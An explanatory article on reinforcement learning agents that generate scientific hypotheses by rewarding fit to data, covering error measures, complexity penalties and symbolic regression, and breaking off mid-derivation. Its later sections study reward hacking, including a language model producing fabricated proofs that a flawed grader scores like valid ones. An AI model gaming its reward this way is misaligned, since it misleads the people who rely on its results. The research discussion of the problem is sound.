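# Reinforcement learning with a model-fit reward for generating scientific hypotheses, and its risk of reward hacking

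## Generating hypotheses by rewarding fit to data

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought higher rewards. Scientists use this method to generate hypotheses. The agent builds an equation, a physical theory or a diagram of causes and effects piece by piece, and its reward, called a fit reward, rises as the result matches measured data more closely.

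In particle physics, one family of theories explains why some particles are much heavier than others by giving each particle a whole-number charge. Nobody knows the charges, so a physicist has to guess a list of them and work out which masses would follow. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) describes an agent that makes these guesses. It starts from a list of charges and raises or lowers one charge by 1. A program then computes the masses implied by the new list and compares them with the measured ones. If the match has improved, the agent receives a reward equal to the improvement. Otherwise, it receives a fixed penalty. Other agents in the survey add or remove particles.

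### States, actions and returns

The state is the current list of charges, and an action is a change to one charge. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action. An episode is one run of actions from a starting point to a finished or abandoned hypothesis. The evaluator is the program that computes the reward, and the hypothesis space is the set of everything the agent can build.

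Training pushes the policy toward a higher return, which adds up the rewards from the current step to the end of the episode and counts later ones for less. Anzalone gives the standard formula:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps after step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an episode has three steps, where the first two worsen the fit and receive a reward of −1 each, and the third receives 10. The return from the start is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2 with $\gamma = 0.9$, but −1 − 0.3 + 0.9 = −0.4 with $\gamma = 0.3$, so the first two steps are worth taking only with the higher discount factor. The choice of $\gamma$ matters for building theories because changing one charge may improve the fit only after a second charge has changed too.

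Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning mainly in that nobody supplies correct answers for the agent to imitate, so it suits problems whose answers nobody knows.

### Changing the form as well as the numbers

Ordinary curve fitting also looks for a close match with data. A person writes down $y = a + bx$, and a computer finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that bring the line nearest to the measured points. These two numbers are free parameters, which the fitting procedure may adjust. The procedure cannot replace the line with another shape, even if a line suits the data badly. Anzalone makes the same point about the standard statistical tools of particle physics, which explore masses and coupling strengths inside a theory whose particles and symmetries a physicist has already fixed. An agent with a fit reward can change the particles and symmetries themselves.

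Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, separates the two levels. A structure $m$ comes first and determines which quantities exist and how they depend on each other. The numerical parameters $\theta$ come second, and their meaning depends on $m$. Murphy's program trains no policy (a large language model suggests structures, and the program weighs them using Bayesian statistics), but its results show why the choice of form matters. In one test, the task was to find the law for the speed of an enzyme reaction from 15 experiments. The true law levels off as the starting substance becomes plentiful. A rival system had settled on a product of powers, which cannot level off whatever its exponents. Its best fit contained temperature raised to the power 25.8 and a leading constant of about $10^{-69}$, and its error was 0.750, against a pass mark of 0.05. Murphy's program found the right form,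 with some superfluous factors attached, and had an error of 0.033. On another reaction, where the true law was a power law, Murphy's program proposed a curve that levels off and failed, while the rival passed.

### A "software scientist" for fluid equations

Bassenne and Lozano-Durán (2020), in *Computational Model Discovery with Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early demonstration of a search over model forms in fluid simulation. Researchers in this field often know the exact equations but lack the computing power to solve them in full, so they need a simpler model of the large-scale flow. Bassenne and Lozano-Durán proposed handing much of the search for such models to what they called a "software scientist".

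Their test case was Burgers' equation, a simple stand-in for a fluid. Here $u$ is velocity and $\nu$ is viscosity. A subscript $t$ stands for the rate of change over time, a subscript $x$ for the rate of change from place to place, and $xx$ for the rate at which that second rate itself changes:

$$u_t = -u\,u_x + \nu\,u_{xx}$$

They removed half of the first term on the right, put an unknown expression $M$ in its place, and left the agent to find $M$. The correct answer was therefore $-\tfrac{1}{2}u\,u_x$. The search ran in a loop of four steps:

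1. A neural network sets the probabilities with which a generator assembles formulas from variables, whole numbers, fractions and operations such as addition, sine and differentiation.
2. The generator produces 100 candidate formulas.
3. A solver inserts each candidate into the equation and computes the flow up to a fixed final time.
4. The evaluator scores each result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring formulas become more probable.

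The reward for candidate $i$ was

$$R_i=\frac{1}{\lVert u_{\text{exact}}-u_{\text{model},i}\rVert+\epsilon}+\frac{\epsilon^{-1}}{n}$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $n$ the number of terms in the formula. The first part is the fit reward and reaches 10 for a perfect match. The second part acts as a complexity penalty, a deduction for each extra component: a formula with one term collects 10, a formula with two terms only 5. The balance between the parts is a human choice, and it has consequences. An exact formula with two terms scores 15. So does a wrong formula with one term whose error is 0.1. In this experiment the right answer happened to have a single term, so brevity and accuracy pointed the same way.

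Bassenne and Lozano-Durán repeated the training 100 times from scratch. After about 220 rounds, or some 22,000 formulas, the probability of finding the exact term was 99%. Drawing formulas at random typically took more than a billion rounds. The agent had evidently learned patterns in which formulas score well, though on an easy problem with noise-free simulated data and a known answer. The method was also a reduced form of reinforcement learning, because the agent produced a whole formula in one action and had no state to track. This is close to a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler works out which of many slot machines pays best. Later systems for finding equations build each formula symbol by symbol.

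### Who put the hypothesis there?

That experiment built formulas from 203 variables and numbers, seven functions that act on one quantity, and four operations that join two. There are about 46 billion ways to write a formula with three slots if each slot holds any variable or number inside any one of the seven functions, though many of these are equivalent. The formulas are in the hypothesis space only in the sense that the rules permit them. Nobody lists them all, so someone still has to write one down before anyone can consider it. When an agent does this with a formula that no person has stated, it is fair to say that the agent has generated a hypothesis.

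The earliest equation-finding programs had trouble meeting that last condition. *Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to BACON, a program that Pat Langley introduced in 1977. BACON multiplied and divided columns of data according to handwritten rules of thumb until some combination came out nearly constant. Given planets' distances $D$ and orbital periods $P$, it formed $D/P$, then $D^2/P$, then $D^3/P^2$, and stopped because that ratio is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law, which astronomers had known for more than three centuries. Alai's *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* objected that programs which only rediscover famous laws are not discovery machines. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* adds that the rediscovery was controversial because the data had, in effect, been cleaned up beforehand. Both criticisms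 also apply to the Burgers' experiment.

They apply less to some later work. Anzalone reports that Halverson, Nelson and Ruehle used an agent to search a class of string theories, with a reward that combined mathematical consistency and closeness to known particle physics. In the search, a certain geometric arrangement never produced an odd number of particle families, and the three physicists then proved that it cannot. Nobody had stated this result before the search.

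The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a deeper objection in 1985. He argued that a computer cannot devise new concepts because it is confined to those in the language its programmers gave it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* responds by citing later programs whose results appeared in refereed journals of astronomy, cancer research and ecology. Those results show that the programs are useful, but not that they can devise new concepts. Bassenne and Lozano-Durán answer more directly that elementary operations combine into complex ones that nobody put in separately, just as a few letters make a great many words. They also concede that the choice of language shapes the search.

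Murphy goes further by expanding the set of structures it searches. When the best current model predicts badly, the program prompts a language model for structures outside the set, fits them and keeps the ones that do well. The search is less confined as a result, but it is still limited by what the language model learned in training and what a person wrote in the prompt.

The objection counts against any claim that the agent invents formulas from nothing, but it does not show that a particular formula was already known. People also often have good reason to restrict the search space. Kramer and colleagues describe Lagramge, a 1997 program that searched only among equations allowed by a grammar encoding expert knowledge, and that solved problems its less restricted predecessor could not. The practical danger is that the space may exclude the correct equation. If a fluid's motion depended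 on temperature, and temperature were missing from the list of variables, the Burgers' agent would still return the best-scoring formula in $u$, $x$ and $t$.

### Generating is separate from testing

Hans Reichenbach called arriving at a hypothesis the context of discovery and defending it the context of justification in his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*. The distinction is much older than the terms, as Richardson notes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*. For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers of science worked only on justification. Karl Popper held that conceiving a theory is a matter for psychology and that logic begins with the tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this position, that no logical method exists for producing new ideas, came to be known as the "discovery machine objection."

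The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had taken a different view. He held that new hypotheses come from a third kind of inference, besides deduction and induction, which he called abduction. Roughly, someone observes a surprising fact C, sees that C would be expected if A were true, and so has reason to suspect that A is true. Many philosophers now use the word for the argument that a hypothesis is probably true because it explains the evidence best, but for Peirce abduction came before any judgment about whether the hypothesis was true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* explains, the reasoner then uses deduction to work out what else would follow from A, and induction to check those consequences and decide how far to believe A.

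Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the schema cannot be the source of the new idea. A already appears in its second step, so somebody must have thought of A before using the schema.

In an agent with a fit reward, the policy proposes the hypothesis A, and the evaluator checks Peirce's second step by computing whether A would lead to the data. Peirce's modest conclusion describes quite well what a high reward justifies, which is suspecting that A is true and testing it. The reward cannot serve as the test, because the agent shaped A to match the same data. A test needs held-out data, which the evaluator never used, or a new experiment.

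Frankfurt also worried that infinitely many hypotheses may account for the same facts, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The encyclopedia suggests a reply on Peirce's behalf, that many hypotheses may entail a fact but only a handful explain it satisfactorily. A plain fit reward cannot distinguish the two, because it measures only how closely the consequences of a hypothesis agree with the data.

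### An agent that tests instead

Reinforcement learning can also train an agent to test hypotheses. In *Empirically Verifying Hypotheses Using Reinforcement Learning*, Marino, Szlam and colleagues (2020) gave an agent a ready-made hypothesis in words, such as that crafting with a stick at a crafting table makes a torch. The agent could move around a small simulated world, pick up objects and try them out, and the world's rules changed with every episode. It ended each episode by declaring the hypothesis true or false, and received a reward of +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. Half the hypotheses were true, so guessing earned an average reward of zero.

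Standard training did no better than chance in three of the four worlds and reached about 60% accuracy in the fourth. The agent had to take informative actions to learn to judge, but it had to judge well to learn from its rewards which actions were informative. It learned either skill quickly when the researchers supplied a perfect version of the other.

To fix this, Marino and colleagues first trained the agent on hypotheses with three parts: a starting condition, an action and a result. During this training, they rewarded the agent simply for making the condition and the result change. Afterwards, its overall accuracy was between 77% and 93%, depending on the world and the variant, including on hypotheses without the three-part form. They left training an agent to generate its own hypotheses to future work.

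The difference in rewards between the two 2020 papers matters more than the difference in tasks. Marino and colleagues could reward true verdicts because they had written the rules of each world and knew the answers. Scientists working on an open question don't know the answer. They can still use a fit reward, which needs only data, but it rewards hypotheses for fitting the data rather than for being true.

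### When the measure becomes the aim

The evaluator measures and rewards a proxy for the true goal, which in science might be a hypothesis that predicts new observations or one that identifies the real mechanism. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that does not serve the true goal, or that harms it. A formal definition compares how policies rank under the proxy with how they rank under the true goal. Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes a poor guide to what it used to track once people start aiming at it.

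For example, managers at a call centre want customers' problems solved, but they pay staff by the number of calls completed per hour. Staff can raise that number by solving problems faster or by hanging up on anyone with a difficult question, and the hourly figures look the same either way.

A search for hypotheses offers similar shortcuts. A formula with as many free parameters as there are measurements can often pass through every point, measurement error included, and earn a nearly perfect fit reward without predicting any new data. An agent can arrive at such a formula without intending to cheat, because training makes whatever earned a high reward more probable, and the reward is based only on the evaluator's number.

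## What a fit reward measures and what it leaves out

Every fit reward is computed from the residuals, the differences between the measured values and the values a hypothesis predicts. The evaluator combines them into one number, and most evaluators then subtract a penalty for complexity. The data do not determine how to do either step, so a person has to choose.

### Measures of error

Let $y_i$ be the $i$th of $n$ measurements and $\hat y_i$ the value that the hypothesis predicts for it. The normalised root-mean-square error is

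$$\text{NRMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{(y_1-\hat y_1)^2+\dots+(y_n-\hat y_n)^2}{n\,\sigma_y^2}}$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the measurements, roughly their typical distance from their own average. Dividing by it removes the units. A perfect match gives 0, and guessing the average every time gives 1. Any function that rises as the error falls, such as $1/(1+\text{NRMSE})$, turns this into a reward.

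Chi-squared divides each residual by the uncertainty $\sigma_i$ of that particular measurement:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

A residual as large as its error bar adds 1 to chi-squared, so a correct hypothesis with $k$ free parameters, fitted to $n$ data points, should have a chi-squared of around $n-k$. A much lower value suggests that the formula fits the noise or that the error bars are too large. A reward that rises as chi-squared falls keeps rising below $n-k$.

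The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gives to the measurements actually obtained. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve of width $\sigma$, it is

$$\ln\mathcal{L}=-\frac{n}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2$$

With $\sigma$ fixed, only the last sum depends on the hypothesis, so ranking by log-likelihood gives the same order as ranking by squared error. Desmond (2025) points out in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* that this holds only if every measurement has the same uncertainty and the errors follow a normal distribution. Most programs for symbolic regression (the search for a short formula that fits a dataset) use squared error anyway.

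Squared error and chi-squared can favor different formulas. Suppose a dataset has a precise measurement with an error bar of 0.1 and a rough one with an error bar of 2. Formula A misses the precise measurement by 0.5 and matches the rough one exactly. Formula B matches the precise measurement exactly and misses the rough one by 1. Formula A has the smaller squared error, 0.25 against 1, but its chi-squared is 25, against 0.25 for B. An agent rewarded for low squared error would learn to produce formula A, even though it misses the precise measurement by five error bars.

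### Charging for complexity

Suppose 100 data points lie roughly along a line. A straight line has 2 free parameters and leaves a total squared error (the residual sum of squares, or RSS) of 110. A polynomial of degree 8 has 9 free parameters and leaves an RSS of 95, so it scores better on raw fit.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both add a charge for each free parameter. Lower scores are better:

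$$\text{AIC}=n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}+2k\qquad\qquad \text{BIC}=n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}+k\ln n$$

For the line, the first term is $100\ln 1.10=9.5$, and the penalty is 4 under AIC or 9.2 under BIC. For the polynomial, the first term is $100\ln 0.95=-5.1$, and the penalty is 18 under AIC or 41.4 under BIC.

| | Line | Degree-8 polynomial | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 110 | 95 | Polynomial |
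| AIC | 13.5 | 12.9 | Polynomial |
| AIC, corrected for small datasets | 13.7 | 14.9 | Line |
| BIC | 18.7 | 36.3 | Line |

The corrected version adds $2k(k+1)/(n-k-1)$ to AIC. Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, call the correction essential for smaller datasets, those with fewer than about 40 data points per parameter. The polynomial has 11 data points per parameter, so by that standard it needs the correction.

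The two hypotheses score almost the same under plain AIC. If the polynomial's squared error had been 96, the line would have scored better. Under BIC, the polynomial would have needed a squared error below 80 to beat the line. Whoever chooses the evaluator's penalty therefore decides which of the two hypotheses the agent presents as a discovery.

Both criteria are valid, but they serve different purposes. According to *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, AIC estimates how well a model will predict new data, while BIC is meant to find the most plausible model, assuming the true one is among the candidates. BIC's penalty per parameter also grows with the amount of data, from 4.6 with 100 data points to 13.8 with a million, while AIC's is always 2.

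BIC's assumption that the true model is among the candidates suits equation search poorly. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes that most formulas in such a search are only approximations, and that the true relationship may lie outside the hypothesis space. Even then, BIC can help keep formulas short.

### Description length

*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) describes another weakness of AIC and BIC, which is that they count free parameters but ignore the form of the equation. The sine wave $a\sin(bx)$ has two free parameters, just like a line, but with a high enough frequency $b$ it can pass close to almost any set of points. Neither criterion penalizes this extra flexibility.

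Minimum description length (MDL) charges for the whole formula. Imagine that a scientist wants to send some measurements to a colleague in as short a message as possible. She can send a formula together with the residuals, from which the colleague can rebuild the data. A better formula leaves smaller residuals, which take up less space, but a longer formula takes up more space itself. The best formula is the one with the shortest total message. Desmond's version measures the length in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits:

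$$L=-\ln\mathcal{L}+\omega\ln u+\sum_j\ln c_j+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\tfrac12\ln I_{ii}+\ln|\hat\theta_i|\right)-\tfrac{k}{2}\ln 3$$

The first term penalizes the residuals. The second penalizes the formula's structure. A formula has $\omega$ places, each holding an operation, a variable or a parameter, so $u$ different symbols can fill them in $u^\omega$ ways. The third term accounts for any whole numbers $c_j$ in the formula.

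The remaining terms give the length of the message needed to send the fitted parameter values $\hat\theta_i$. The Fisher information $I_{ii}$ measures how sharply the fit worsens when parameter $i$ moves away from its best value. If it worsens sharply, the scientist has to send more decimal places. The fast sine wave therefore needs a longer message under MDL, because its frequency has to be exactly right. Desmond picks the rounding that makes the total shortest, and the $\ln 3$ term comes from that rounding and from sending each parameter's sign.

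In the example of the 100 data points, the line has 5 places and 4 kinds of symbol (plus, times, $x$ and a parameter), so its structure takes $5\ln 4=6.9$ nats to describe. The polynomial needs 33 places with the same four symbols, or 45.7 nats. Its better fit saves only 7.3 nats, so the line scores much better even before counting the polynomial's extra parameter values.

Soltani and colleagues tested the criteria on seven known formulas. For each formula, they generated 100 noisy data points and made 100 overfitted alternatives by replacing part of the formula with random pieces and refitting the numbers. When they ranked the candidates, the true formula came, on average, 62nd by raw error, ninth by AIC, sixth by BIC and fifth by description length.

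So a penalty helps a great deal, but none of the three criteria ranked the true formula first for any of the seven. Soltani and colleagues also gave the criteria the exact size of the noise, which scientists rarely know. They also cite a study by Ramlan and colleagues on 20 real datasets, in which no criterion was reliable. Those that favoured accuracy often overfitted, and those that favoured simplicity underfitted.

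### When the penalty picks the theory

Desmond's own results show how much can depend on the penalty. One task was to find a formula for the expansion rate of the universe, $H$, in terms of redshift $z$, which measures how much that expansion has stretched the light from a distant object. The standard theory gives

$$H^2=H_0^2\left(\Omega_\Lambda+\Omega_m(1+z)^3\right)$$

Desmond's program scored every formula up to a certain length on 32 measurements. The best-scoring formula, $H^2=\theta_0(1+z)^2$, was rated about 1,240 times as probable as the standard equation. On a separate set of 1,590 exploding stars, a different short formula beat the standard equation by a factor of 136.

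Desmond does not conclude that the standard theory is wrong. The curves nearly coincide over the range of the data, so the shorter formulas score better because of their length. In a related test on galaxies, Desmond reports that artificial data generated from a known law of gravity also led the program to formulas that broke that law at low accelerations. With data of that quality, the search would have missed the law even if real galaxies followed it.

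Changing the penalty can change which formula ranks first. Another task concerned the field that may have driven a burst of expansion just after the Big Bang. Only three measured numbers constrain the theory. The formula that gave the shortest description was $\exp(-\exp(\exp(\exp\phi)))$, which Desmond thinks is unlikely to follow from sensible physics.

Desmond then replaced the penalty for structure with one learned from a catalogue of published theories, so that familiar combinations of symbols incurred little penalty. With the same data and one set of permitted operations, the best-scoring formula became $\theta_0(\theta_1+(\ln\phi)^2)$. It looks more like physics because the new penalty favours formulas that resemble existing physics, which is a drawback if the aim is to find something unlike it.

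### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

A designer who wants both accuracy and brevity usually combines them in a weighted sum, such as

$$R=-E-\lambda C$$

where $E$ is the error, $C$ is the complexity and $\lambda$ is the weight. AIC and BIC have this form too, with the error on a logarithmic scale. The weight is an exchange rate: it fixes how much accuracy one extra symbol has to buy. Statistical theory supplies the rate for AIC and BIC, but in most other rewards the designer picks it. The total then hides the trade, which is how a wrong formula could tie with an exact one in the Burgers' experiment.

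A weighted sum can also put a reasonable hypothesis out of reach. Suppose that there are three candidates:

- A has 1 symbol and an error of 10.
- B has 5 symbols and an error of 7.
- C has 9 symbols and an error of 0.

B beats A only if $\lambda$ is below 0.75, and it beats C only if $\lambda$ is above 1.75, so no weight selects B, even though neither A nor C is both shorter and more accurate than B. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) shows the same effect on a continuous trade-off curve whose middle lies on the worse side of the straight line between its endpoints. The weighted sum selects one of the two endpoints whatever the weight.

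*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems for agents with several aims, reports that most reinforcement learning methods for such problems still use weighted sums for their simplicity. It got better results on such curves with a smoothed score based on whichever aim is furthest from its ideal value. This score requires an estimate of each ideal value, which the agent has to revise as it learns.

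The alternative is to keep several hypotheses. One hypothesis dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of hypotheses that no other hypothesis dominates, and it includes A, B and C. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) explains that many symbolic regression programs use dominance to choose which formulas to keep for the next round.

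A front avoids fixing the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity during the search, but someone still has to choose a formula from it. *EvoMO-SR* (2026), which describes a program that evolves formulas with a language model, lists three rules for choosing: take the simplest formula, the most accurate one, or the one at the "knee", where further gains in accuracy stop justifying the extra complexity. These rules can lead to very different results. In three of the paper's test problems, formulas beyond the knee were several orders of magnitude more accurate.

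Desmond notes that the choice of complexity measure also changes which formulas are on the front. The program might count symbols, count the layers of nested operations or measure how strongly the formula curves.

Standard reinforcement learning needs a single number as the reward after each action. A program can store a front of everything the agent has found, but it still needs a formula to calculate that number. Anzalone mentions multi-objective reinforcement learning as a way to postpone choosing the weights until after training. A scientist still has to choose them, but can see the trade-offs first.

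### What no measure of fit contains

A close fit does not show that a hypothesis holds outside the range of the data. *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression* (2026) gives an example from PySR, a popular symbolic regression program. From its Pareto front, the program's default rule chose

$$\exp(x-2.146)-1.808$$

This formula had an $R^2$ of 0.82 on the data, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The front also included a longer formula, $\sin(0.167x+0.608)(x-3.148)$. At $x=2$, the edge of the data, the two formulas give almost the same value, −0.94 and −0.93. At $x=5$, they give 15.5 and 1.8.

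Between 3 and 5, the chosen formula had an $R^2$ of −43.1, so its squared error was 44 times that of always predicting the average. The longer formula had an $R^2$ of 0.48. Held-out data from the original range would probably not have exposed the problem. A heavier complexity penalty would not have helped either, because the chosen formula was already the shorter one.

A close fit also does not show that the proposed mechanism is real. A metal rod grows longer as it warms, so a line that predicts its length from its temperature fits well. A line that predicts its temperature from its length has exactly the same NRMSE, even though cutting the rod shorter would not cool it. The evaluator receives only predictions and measurements, which cannot show whether temperature affects length or length affects temperature.

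A fit reward doesn't measure novelty either. Kepler's third law fits the planets as well today as it did when Kepler published it, so a fit reward would give BACON's rediscovery of it full marks. The law also doesn't explain why $D^3/P^2$ is the same for every planet. Newton's theory of gravity does, but an agent rewarded for fitting a table of distances and periods would gain almost nothing by finding it. Some designers reward novelty separately, using measures such as Bayesian surprise, which is how far a result shifts prior beliefs, but this is also an imperfect proxy.

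### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy that can mislead. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if the agent has two policies available, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

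$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

The proxy and true rewards are hackable if the proxy ranks some policy $\pi$ above another policy $\pi'$ and the true reward ranks them the other way round. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy change that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

One example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. One proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, and another counts only the attic.

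| Rooms the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the reverse. The proxy that counts two rooms is unhackable here because it never reverses the owner's ranking, though it gives equal scores to some policies that the owner would rank differently.

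Even this proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has an expected true reward of 1.5 and an expected proxy reward of 0.5. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the agent can use any policy that chooses actions probabilistically, as most reinforcement learning agents can, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on expected return being a sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small change in the action probabilities raises expected return under one and lowers it under the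 other.

Limiting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem, but a useful unhackable proxy exists when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a condition missing from the original theorem. The condition fails only in unusual cases where the policies' action counts all lie on a single line.

The definition also applies to a search for equations. Suppose the true goal is to predict new data, and the degree-8 polynomial predicts them worse than the line does. Raw fit is then hackable, because a policy that always submits the polynomial scores higher on raw fit than one that always submits the line, but does worse on the true goal.

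Skalse and colleagues call this standard "arguably too strict". One reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, no matter how small the loss or how unlikely the agent is to find it. They stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly notes that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to tell whether the trained policy will do good or harm.

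*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by what the agent ends up doing. The definition starts from an existing base policy, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise together. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In one of the paper's examples, the base policy is typical human driving, the true goal is a short commute and the proxy is average speed. In a search for equations, the base could be the formula that scientists already use. The agent would then be hacking the reward if its best-scoring formula predicted new data worse than the existing one.

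### The proxy compression hypothesis

These definitions establish when a proxy and a goal conflict, but they do not explain where the conflicts come from. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose an explanation that they call the proxy compression hypothesis. They developed it for language models, where the true goal depends on many features $z$ of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses these features into a single score:

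$$e(x,y)=C(z;x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the answer and $C$ is the compression. Because $C$ discards information, different behaviours can receive the same score. For example, a flawed grader might give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever earns a high score with the least effort, and fabrication often takes less effort. In the third part of the account, the policy and the evaluator may adapt to each other over repeated rounds in a way that preserves the evaluator's blind spots.

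The account also predicts which error an agent will make. Among hypotheses with equal scores, the agent should settle on the one that is easiest to reach. In a search for equations, which one is easiest would depend on the operations the generator uses most readily, not on the data. For example, the evaluator gives the two lines for the metal rod the same score, so the agent could return either.

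Wang and colleagues propose this hypothesis in a survey to organise other researchers' findings, but they do not prove it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves a related claim that, under five assumptions, an optimised agent puts too little effort into any quality the evaluation does not cover. One assumption is that the agent's resources are limited. The proof is therefore less relevant where the agent can improve the fit and approach the truth with the same step, as it could in the Burgers' experiment.

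In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) objects that compressing a task into a single number does not by itself make hacking inevitable, because that number can preserve the entire ranking the task needs. If an evaluator adds the same constant to every true score, all its scores are wrong, but optimising them does no harm. The damage depends on which behaviours the evaluator overrates and how easily the search reaches them.

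Wahi illustrates this with five possible outputs whose average true quality is 0.31. A program draws a sample of outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In one version, the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. As the sample grows, the average quality of the chosen output rises to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the worse of the two comes to appear in almost every sample. In the other, the proxy overrates a common, worthless output, and quality falls from the start. Stopping the search early would help in the first version but not in the second.

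## Building equations from data

The agent in the Burgers' experiment produced a whole formula in a single action, whereas deep symbolic regression builds a formula one symbol at a time. In *Deep Symbolic Regression* (2019), Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the symbols and rewarded it for how well its formulas fit the data. Researchers were still using their training method in late 2026.

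### A formula as a sequence of symbols

A formula can be written as a tree. In $\sin(cx)/\log(y)$, the division comes last in the calculation, so it sits at the top. Its left branch holds the sine, then a multiplication, then the constant $c$ and the variable $x$. Its right branch holds the logarithm and $y$. Reading from the top and finishing each left branch before starting the right one gives seven symbols:

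$$\div,\ \sin,\ \times,\ c,\ x,\ \log,\ y$$

This sequence needs no brackets, because division always takes two inputs, sine takes one and a variable takes none. The program detects the end of the formula by counting the empty places in the tree, starting at 1. Each symbol fills one place and opens one for each of its inputs. Here the count runs 2, 2, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, and the formula is complete when it reaches 0.

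Each symbol is an action, and a finished formula ends the episode. The policy is a recurrent neural network, which works through a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. At each step it outputs a probability for every available symbol, and the program draws one at random. The probability of a whole formula $\tau$ is the product of the probabilities of its symbols:

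$$p(\tau\mid\theta)=\prod_{i} p(\tau_i\mid\tau_1,\dots,\tau_{i-1};\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Neighbouring symbols in the sequence can be far apart in the tree. In the example, the logarithm comes straight after $x$ but is four branches away from it. Petersen and colleagues therefore gave the network two symbols as inputs: the one directly above the empty position and the one beside it, if there was one. When the network chooses the logarithm, its inputs are the division and the sine.

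Before each draw, the program sets the probability of any forbidden symbol to zero and scales up the others so that they sum to 1. The rules were:

- A formula has between 4 and 30 symbols.
- An operation cannot act on constants alone, since the result would be just another constant.
- A function cannot act directly on its inverse, as in $\log(\exp(x))$.
- A sine or cosine cannot appear anywhere inside another.

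The last rule excludes formulas that make mathematical sense. Petersen and colleagues justified the rule by saying that such formulas hardly ever occur in science, but the agent could never find a law that broke it. Restricting formulas by their physical units is safer. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (Boussif, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor called PhySO, which uses the same learning algorithm but also rules out combinations whose units don't match, such as a velocity plus a time.

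### From formula to reward

The network decides where a constant goes but not its value. Before scoring a formula, the program sets every constant to 1 and runs a standard optimisation routine that adjusts the values until the fit stops improving. This takes much of the computing time, so Petersen and colleagues allowed at most three constants per formula.

The reward is $R(\tau)=1/(1+\text{NRMSE})$, so a perfect fit scores 1 and a formula no better than guessing the average scores 0.5. A formula that fails to compute, such as one that takes the logarithm of a negative number, scores 0. The reward has no complexity penalty, so only the limits on symbols and constants keep the formulas short.

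### Learning from the average

The usual aim in reinforcement learning is to raise the average reward, which is the sum over all possible formulas of probability times reward:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p(\tau\mid\theta)\,R(\tau)$$

The training program needs the gradient of $J$, written $\nabla_\theta J$, which is the direction in which to change the weights so that $J$ rises fastest. The weights affect how probable a formula is but not how well it fits, so only $p$ changes:

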